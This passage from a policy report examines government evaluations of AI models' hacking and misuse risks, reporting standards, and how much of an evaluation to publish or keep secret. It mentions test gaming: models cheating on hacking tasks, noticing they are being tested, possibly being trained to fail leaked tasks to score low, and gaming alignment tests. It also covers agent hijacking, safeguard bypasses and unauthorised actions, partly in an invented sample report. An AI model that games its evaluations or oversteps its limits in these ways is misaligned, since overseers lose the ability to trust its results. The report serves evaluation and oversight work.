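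The single scale makes progress easy to follow, but it hides differences that matter for security. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics but well behind it in hacking. The eight-month figure weights five fields equally, including mathematics, so a water utility should look at the hacking score instead.

### Later reports with fuller detail

CAISI published much more detail in July, a month after the Wall Street Journal reported a White House clampdown (cited in Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Its 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2 includes standard errors, computing budgets and the safeguards active in each test. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, on the hacking benchmark where CAISI had put V4 Pro at 32%.

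The assessment also covers attack resistance. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, chose the most effective one for each model on one set of scenarios, and measured it on another. None worked against GLM-5.2. In automated tests with attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

The model's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component. Reporting only the refusal rate for the 30 requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

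Later that month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a joint test of Moonshot's latest model at the time. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes noted that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They gave no confidence interval for the one success in ten, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

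CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. A report two weeks later gave it 24%. The later report doesn't state the computing budget for this test, so readers can't tell whether the settings changed.

### Scoring the V4 Pro report

The V4 Pro report is short enough to score against STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, expected it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The scores below are for the report's hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Eighteen of STREAM's criteria apply to this test. The others concern human or AI graders, human participants, and the time a developer had to review results before release.

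| Category | Points | What earned them | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 0 of 3 | Nothing | A type of attacker; a score that would cause concern; an example task |
| Test construction | 1 of 3 | Origin of the tasks; score as percentage solved | How many of the 285 tasks V4 Pro attempted |
| Elicitation | 0.5 of 3 | Agent software, settings and computing budget | Which safeguards were active |
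| Model performance | 0.5 of 3 | The score of 32% | Uncertainty for that score; results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 0.5 of 2 | Scores for three other models | A reason for having no human scores |
| Interpretation | 0 of 4 | Nothing | A conclusion about risk; results that would have changed it; expected improvement; disagreements among evaluators |
| Total | 2.5 of 18 | | |

A more generous scorer might give half a point each for naming the model, for the size of the full test, for the conclusion about capability and for discussing why DeepSeek's own results looked better, which would bring the total to 4.5. Even on a strict reading, the report at least partly satisfies five criteria, which is about as good as the best-reported test for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

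The low score doesn't mean that CAISI tested badly, and CAISI had not promised to follow STREAM. It had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, which made it harder to pick unflattering ones. It also used some private tests and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. These steps earn little or no credit under STREAM. Most of the missing details would take a sentence or two to add, and the GLM-5.2 assessment already includes the number of hacking tasks, the safeguards and the standard error.

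### Criticism of the evaluations

The September 2025 evaluation drew the sharpest criticism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called it a "hit piece" that was about control and not security, and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. The results therefore don't prove sabotage, but a model that is easy to hijack is a problem for a company using it even if its developer didn't sabotage it.

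The political framing is harder to defend. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The press soon reported this warning alongside the test results, for example in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Lutnick's department also promotes American technology, so foreign readers had reason to wonder whether it would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

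CAISI's later reports partly answer this. None of the four described above quotes a politician, and all include results that favour the Chinese models. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score of seven models on one mathematics test, and V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI could do more by publishing equally detailed reports on American models. The evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that the institute published in December 2024 is a precedent.

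The choice of comparison models can also affect the result. In September 2025 NIST announced that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. iHLS identified it as GPT-5-mini and noted that CAISI had matched the models by performance rather than size. That is reasonable for a buyer, who pays for results, but a single comparison model is weak evidence of American prices in general. For V4 Pro, CAISI explained that it had excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token (a small piece of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

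A more serious objection is that, in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models had protection that the Chinese ones lacked. CAISI tested the safeguards of closed American models as customers get them, including any extra filters, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added filters. The Chinese companies' own online services might have done better. CAISI says it tested the Chinese models as someone who downloads them would get them, and warns that tests of the online services might give different results.

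The two comparisons are useful to different buyers. A hospital choosing between an American online service and a model on its own computers needs CAISI's comparison. A hospital that has already decided to run its own model should compare the Chinese models with American open-weight ones. CAISI included one of these American models, gpt-oss, in September 2025, but the announcement doesn't give its attack-resistance results separately. A baseline report should always list results for American open-weight models separately.

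### A sample report

The report below is for an invented model and uses the six threats and some of the triggers proposed earlier. In the hacking test, the model solved 44 of the first 100 tasks, above the 42% trigger. The evaluator then ran 300 more tasks under a plan fixed in advance, with a trigger of 46% for all 400.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 3 by Alder Labs, build 3.0.4 of 12 November 2026; identical to the released version; closed weights |
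| Evaluator | Outside laboratory, paid by the developer, which could comment on the draft but not change it |
| Safeguards | Off for capability tests; on, as customers get them, for attack tests |
| Elicitation | Three engineers for 15 working days; command line; up to 2 million tokens per attempt; prompts tuned on 50 separate tasks; no internet access in hacking tests |
| Scoring | Programs checked hacking and agent tasks; two specialists graded each science answer without knowing its source, and agreed on 91% |
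| Log review | Staff read the logs of all apparent hacking successes and counted five cheats as failures; the model mentioned being tested in 7% of transcripts |

| Threat | Test | Result (95% interval) | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | 400 private tasks | 164 solved: 41% (36–46%) | Open-weight reference model, 33%; 12 professionals, 57% | Below the 46% trigger |
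| Help with biological weapons | 200 open-ended questions | 104 correct: 52% (45–59%) | 24 experts, 39% | Above the 42% trigger; serious help possible |
| Help with chemical weapons | 150 open-ended questions | 57 correct: 38% (30–46%) | 16 experts, 50% | Below the 42% trigger |
| Safeguard bypass | Five testers with paid accounts, 40 hours each | Two succeeded, after 17 and 31 hours; three needed more than 40 | Heron 2: all five within 12 hours | Stronger than Heron 2, but a skilled attacker can succeed |
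| Agent hijacking, known attacks | 200 scenarios, one attempt each | 3 hijacked: 1.5% (0.3–4.3%) | Reference model, 11% | Qualifies for adaptive test |
| Agent hijacking, adaptive attacks | 40 scenarios, up to 100 attempts each | 9 hijacked: 23% (11–38%); five of the nine involved payments | Reference model, 68% | A person should approve payments |
| Unauthorised actions | 300 tasks with clear limits | 2 breaches: 0.7% (0.1–2.4%) | Reference model, 5 breaches | Warning sign; developer must investigate both |

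| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Release with safeguards on; treat as high-risk for biology until a written uplift trial reports in March 2027 |
| What would have changed it | A score of at least 46% for hacking or 42% for chemistry, or below 42% for biology; lodged with a government institute before testing |
| Disagreement | One of four reviewers wanted a higher hacking level because scores were still rising with the computing budget |
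| Outlook | Better tools could take the hacking score past its trigger within six months |
| Time for review | Nine working days between the last result and the release decision |
| Withheld | Science questions and the text of working bypasses; the government institute read them and confirmed that the report describes them accurately |
| Not tested | Weight theft and poisoned training data; an outside auditor put the developer at RAND security level 3 in October 2026 |
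| Expiry | Scores below a trigger stop counting as reassurance on 1 June 2027 |

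## What to publish and what to keep confidential

The Heron 3 report leaves out the science questions and the working bypasses, and few people would object. The US government withholds far more. It has published a good deal about how to test a model, but not what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model". An agency that makes a single decision about whether to keep its evaluation secret will probably get it wrong, because it holds five kinds of information and the arguments for secrecy differ for each.

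| What the agency holds | Reasons to keep it secret | Reasons to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: how to choose tasks, elicit ability and score answers | Developers learn what evaluators don't check | Others can use the baseline and find mistakes in it |
| Test items: tasks, answers and attacks | Developers can train on them; some would help an attacker | Outsiders can find wrong answers and badly chosen tasks |
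| Thresholds | Developers can aim just below them; they hint at what the government fears | Companies can plan and can contest a decision; buyers can interpret a score |
| Results | They show attackers which model to use; they may expose trade secrets | Buyers can compare models; critics can check the agency's conclusions |
| Threat intelligence: what the agency knows about attackers and unrepaired flaws | It reveals sources, and what the agency has and hasn't noticed | Evaluators need to know what kind of attacker to imitate |

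Evaluation methods are the easiest to publish. Developers devise many of them, so keeping them secret would mainly hamper small evaluators and buyers. One exception is a technique that generates new bypasses automatically, because it is as useful to an attacker as to a tester.

Threat intelligence is the hardest material to make decisions about. A classified hacking test could include flaws in real software that the NSA has found and the manufacturer has not fixed. Publishing the test would reveal those flaws to attackers, and even naming the software would show them where to look. The agency running the tests can still describe the attackers it has in mind in general terms, as RAND did when it specified the number of people, time and budget an attacker would have at each of its security levels.

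A would-be attacker could use published results to choose which model to try first. This is a fairly weak objection to publishing hacking results, since an attacker can try several models in an afternoon and developers advertise how well their models write code. The objection is stronger for biology, where an amateur can't easily tell good advice from bad.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that this is why Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a large say in what outside evaluators publish about them. An evaluator inside a company may well see training methods that rivals would like to copy. But a score on a government's hacking test reveals little about how the developer built the model, so a baseline could let developers redact technical details and still require them to publish every score.

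*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason for openness that applies especially to new fields. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or just taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore thinks that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety, and that nobody can develop standards from judgements whose evidence they cannot see. The argument is weaker for hacking tests, where a computer can check whether the model broke in, than for tests of unauthorised actions.

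### How leaked items distort a score

Suppose that 30% of the tasks in a hacking test have leaked into a model's training data, and the model always solves those. If it can solve 40% of similar tasks that it has never seen, it will score 58%:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

More generally, if ℓ is the share of tasks that leaked and p is the model's true ability:

score = ℓ + (1 − ℓ)p

The error is ℓ(1 − p), so leaks inflate the scores of weak models most.

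| True ability | Score with 10% leaked | Score with 30% leaked | Score with 50% leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 37% | 55% |
| 40% | 46% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 86% | 90% |

If 30% of the tasks have leaked, the measured gap between the weakest and strongest models in the table shrinks from 70 points to 49. If only one developer's training data included the leaked tasks, the ranking could also be wrong. A model with a true ability of 40% would score 58% and rank above a model that scored 50% without training on them.

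If leaks inflate a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, the result is a false alarm, which wastes time but is fairly safe. But leaks can also hide a danger, because a developer that wanted a low score could train its model to fail the leaked tasks. If 30% of the tasks leaked, a model with a true ability of 55% would then score 38.5% (0.7 × 55%), below the 42% trigger proposed earlier. In a hijacking test, leaks make a model look safer even if nobody intends to cheat. If attackers really succeed 10% of the time, but the model has learned to resist the 30% of attacks that leaked, the measured rate will be 7%.

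An evaluator can detect leaks by holding back some tasks, chosen at random, and comparing the model's scores on the public and held-back sets. If a model scores 58% on 100 public tasks and 40% on 100 held-back ones, the standard error of the 18-point difference is about 7 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 25 held-back tasks, the standard error rises to 11 points, and the same difference could be luck. A small held-back set is not much use for detecting leaks or for providing a score unaffected by them.

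### The American case

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They had to consult several other officials, including NIST's director. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting a shorter list of officials that omits NIST.

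The text published by the White House applies the word "classified" to the benchmarking process. It does not require the threshold to be secret, and it lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials chose how much to withhold. Even before this, NIST's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

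Amrith Ramkumar first reported the administration's restrictions on CAISI in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June, a week after the order. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. CAISI was expected to continue testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal report, which the Office of Senator Budd later cited.

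The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rivalry between agencies may also have been a factor, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the paper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

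Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and called its expertise critical, but argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He wanted the two agencies to work together, with CAISI publishing "to the extent possible".

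Despite the pause, CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Officials may have exempted foreign models, since both are Chinese, or the pause may have lapsed for a while. In November the Associated Press reported, in the article ABC News carried, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

#### The framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the voluntary framework for testing models. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said only that the work had met its deadline and that talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

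Officials discussed the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that the reason was unclear. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

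Some of the contents reached the press anyway. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and the government would hold them in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Even the developer's staff would have limited access during the review.

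Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Companies that release them were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would turn to closed models that seemed to have government approval. Secrecy caused these concerns, and officials could resolve them with a brief public statement on whether open-weight models are eligible.

Pressure to publish grew on 1 September, when the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies after requesting the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on the group's behalf that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight. This claim goes further than the order's text, which forbids a licensing requirement, but officials will find it hard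 to refute while the framework is secret.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to the president. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework for national security or confidentiality, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress could not legislate well without seeing the rules.

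The government released 132 pages of records in mid-September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The government also reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about further documents. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had then declined to produce the key ones.

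#### The government's reasons

In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the accompanying index of withheld records.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
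| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The office wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also said it had drawn the trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were approving early users of a model five weeks before they finished the framework.

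The commercial reason for withholding the customer lists is plausible, but the office did not give that reason for withholding the framework itself. National security could justify hiding a threshold or a description of the tests, but it is harder to see how it could justify hiding all seven pages of the procedure, including which models are eligible and how a company applies. Officials had already discussed the proposal with several companies, though those companies may not have seen the whole text. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

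Meanwhile, NIST published guidance on practices for control incidents in October and draft guidance on attacks and uplift trials in November. The NSA helped write the October guidance but kept its own tests classified. The government was treating methods and thresholds differently, which is defensible. But it had also kept the framework's administrative rules secret, and the arguments for secrecy are weakest for those rules.

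Congress has shown some interest in changing this. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to set federal safety standards and have models tested independently (CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026)). A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian-led framework. Cairncross, one of the officials behind the pause in CAISI's reports, has left his post, as Otto (2026) reported on 19 November in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*. The framework was still unpublished in early December.

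### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists objected on 9 October that the NSA's director both sets and applies the standard for covered models, with no outside check. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. Three officials share the task of determining the threshold, but the order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That phrase could mean the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. The objection holds on any reading because the other agencies involved are also inside the classified process.

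Suppose the NSA tests a model with too small a computing budget and the model scores just below the threshold. The developer avoids the review, so it has no reason to complain, and buyers never learn that there was a test. An error that put a model over the threshold would be easier to notice because the developer would object, but the developer could not show what had gone wrong without seeing the test settings.

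The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Contractors run these centres, but each depends on federal support and has a long-term relationship with the agency that provides it (Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026)). The Federation suggests four, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned and have secure buildings and technical staff.

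The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees and have no stake in whether a model qualifies. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, in which outside assessors test a cloud service before a federal agency authorises it. The centres should be more independent of developers than FedRAMP's assessors are of cloud companies, which usually hire and pay their assessors.

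The Federation concedes that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. The time could still matter, because the order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and a ten-day outside assessment would use a third of that period. The assessors could save time by working alongside the NSA's testers and repeating only a sample of the tasks.

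A more serious weakness is that the centres would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department pays for the four centres, and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that reported an embarrassing mistake would be criticising its main customer. Congress could reduce the problem by assigning some assessments to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which also do classified work but have a different sponsor. The proposal would also let the NSA set the threshold, so the assessors would need explicit permission to question it.

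The Federation's other recommendation is easier to adopt. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for becoming a trusted partner. The government could then keep the list of partners confidential, and a hospital or water utility could still find out whether it might qualify.

### The Canadian case for openness by default

The Canadian AI safety institute published a more general rule in July 2026 as part of the international network's work. *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) argues that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and withhold particular details for stated reasons. At a minimum, they should disclose an evaluation's purpose, its method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

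The institute would withhold attack techniques that would help someone misuse a model, test items that developers could train on, and datasets with dangerous contents, such as questions about making weapons. Evaluators should still publish useful information about what they withhold. For a secret set of chemistry questions, they could explain how experts wrote and checked the questions, give the number in each subject, and write a few harmless examples in the same style.

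How much an evaluator shares also depends on the reader. The institute distinguishes three audiences:

- The public gets enough to understand and judge the result, without details that would help an attacker.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and other institutes in the network, can receive more sensitive information under suitable controls.
- Developers may need full details of a weakness so that they can repair it.

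For a successful bypass, the public report might state how many hours it took and which subjects it affected. Another government's institute could receive the method, and the developer would get the exact text. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a similar division for exchanges between the two countries' institutes, with categories of information to share, to withhold and to consider case by case.

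The Canadian institute does not specify how many test items to hold back, but it thinks evaluators can substantially reduce the risk of developers training to the test only by withholding a large proportion. A developer can use the published items to generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on those. The model would then do better on the held-back items too, even though nobody leaked them. Comparing public and private scores would not reveal this, because both would rise.

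Under the institute's approach, officials would have to explain why each part of the seven-page framework they wanted to withhold was dangerous, and could not withhold the whole document because of one dangerous paragraph. The institute's paper is less useful on the other disputes in Washington, because it does not discuss thresholds or classified intelligence and leaves evaluators to judge what is sensitive. An official hiding an embarrassing result could also claim to be practising "selective disclosure". A baseline should therefore require a public list of what the evaluator withheld, with the reason for each item.

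### Four workable designs

| Design | What the public sees | What stays secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back items | Method, sample tasks and results | The tasks used for scoring | New tasks are expensive, and testing can expose them |
| Public levels with secret thresholds | A description of each level, and each model's level | The score that separates the levels | Large developers can work out the threshold |
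| Cleared outside reviewers | Who reviewed the evidence, and their conclusions | Tasks, thresholds and evidence | Everyone else has to trust the reviewers |
| Delayed release | Results and retired tasks, after a fixed period | The same material until then | Buyers may get the results too late |

NIST has started on the first design with its AI Technology Evaluation, a programme Kelley described in July 2026 that uses exclusive test data. A government can publish the rules of such a programme without revealing the tasks in advance, and it could use the same arrangement for tests of hacking or hijacking.

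Keeping the tasks secret takes some effort because the evaluator has to give them to the model. If an evaluator tests a closed model over the internet, every task passes through the developer's computers, and the developer could save it. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator would have difficulty detecting a breach. Running the model on government computers is safer for the tasks, though developers will worry about the security of their weights. Open-weight models avoid the problem because the evaluator can run them without any connection to the developer.

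The agency also has to keep replacing tasks. If writing and checking one hacking task takes $2,000 of an expert's time, replacing 400 a year costs $800,000. That would be 8% of CAISI's budget, spent on a single threat. Sharing the work with other countries' institutes would reduce the cost but give more people access to the tasks.

One seemingly easy compromise is to keep the thresholds secret. The agency would publish what each level means and which level a model reached, but not the scores that separate the levels. Developers could not then keep training or testing a model until it scored just below a threshold. A foreign government would also learn less about how much hacking ability American officials think their networks can withstand.

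The threshold would probably not stay secret. Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If a company learns that a model scoring 38% on its own version of the test did not qualify and one scoring 44% did, it knows roughly where the threshold is. The companies with the most models would find out first, and a newcomer might never find out. A better arrangement would combine a public trigger with a secret threshold. For example, any model that scored above 35% would go to the NSA for classified tests. Every developer would know when to expect a review but could infer little about the secret threshold from the public trigger.

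Cleared reviewers are most useful when no version of the evidence can be made public, as with real software flaws. They should publish more than a statement that they were satisfied. If reviewers checked 60 of the 400 tasks and found faults in three, they could report an error rate of about 5%, with a range of 1% to 14%, without describing any task. They could also confirm that the agency set its threshold before seeing the results. They would need the right to publish disagreements, since officials could otherwise keep unfavourable reviews secret.

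Security researchers often give a manufacturer about 90 days to repair a software flaw before they describe it publicly. An agency that found a way to bypass a model's safeguards could likewise withhold the details until the developer had fixed the problem. It could also publish test tasks once it retired them, so that outsiders could check the answer keys for errors and recalculate old scores. They would find the errors late, but the agency could avoid repeating them.

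The agency should publish results after only a short delay. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by only a few months, so withholding a closed model's hacking score for a year would protect little. Meanwhile, buyers would have to choose models without it. The agency could publish a model's level on the day the model is released, its scores a few months later, and the tasks only after the agency has stopped using them.

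### What cryptographic testing can teach

NIST's programme for testing cryptographic products is a precedent for publishing results, as well as a model for accrediting auditors. NIST and its Canadian partner review laboratories' reports on whether products meet the public standard, FIPS 140-3. Anyone, including a foreign buyer or a small bank, can then look up a validated product and see which version passed and at which of four security levels, without asking the NSA.

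Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. A good system stays secure as long as the key is secret, so publishing the design helps defenders more than attackers. Openness also lets outsiders check the government. In 2006 NIST published a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret value that let them predict its output. NIST didn't advise against using the generator until 2013, after press reports based on leaked NSA documents. It later withdrew the generator. Publication didn't prevent the mistake or lead to a quick repair, but the two researchers could hardly have found the weakness if the standard had been classified.

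NIST's testing of encryption products is a good precedent for public methods, accredited laboratories and a public list of results, but a poor one for handling test items. NIST can publish everything about how it checks that a product implements an encryption method correctly, because a computer can generate new inputs and calculate the right outputs for each test. Nobody can generate realistic hacking tasks as easily, and AI models, unlike encryption products, can learn from old tests.

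A pass also means something different. An encryption method has an exact specification, so a product's output is either right or wrong, but a low hacking score may only mean that the test was weak. Cryptographic validations normally last five years, whereas a low hacking score may be out of date in six months. Some products have also waited more than a year for cryptographic validation. An AI programme with similar delays would mostly certify models that developers had already replaced.
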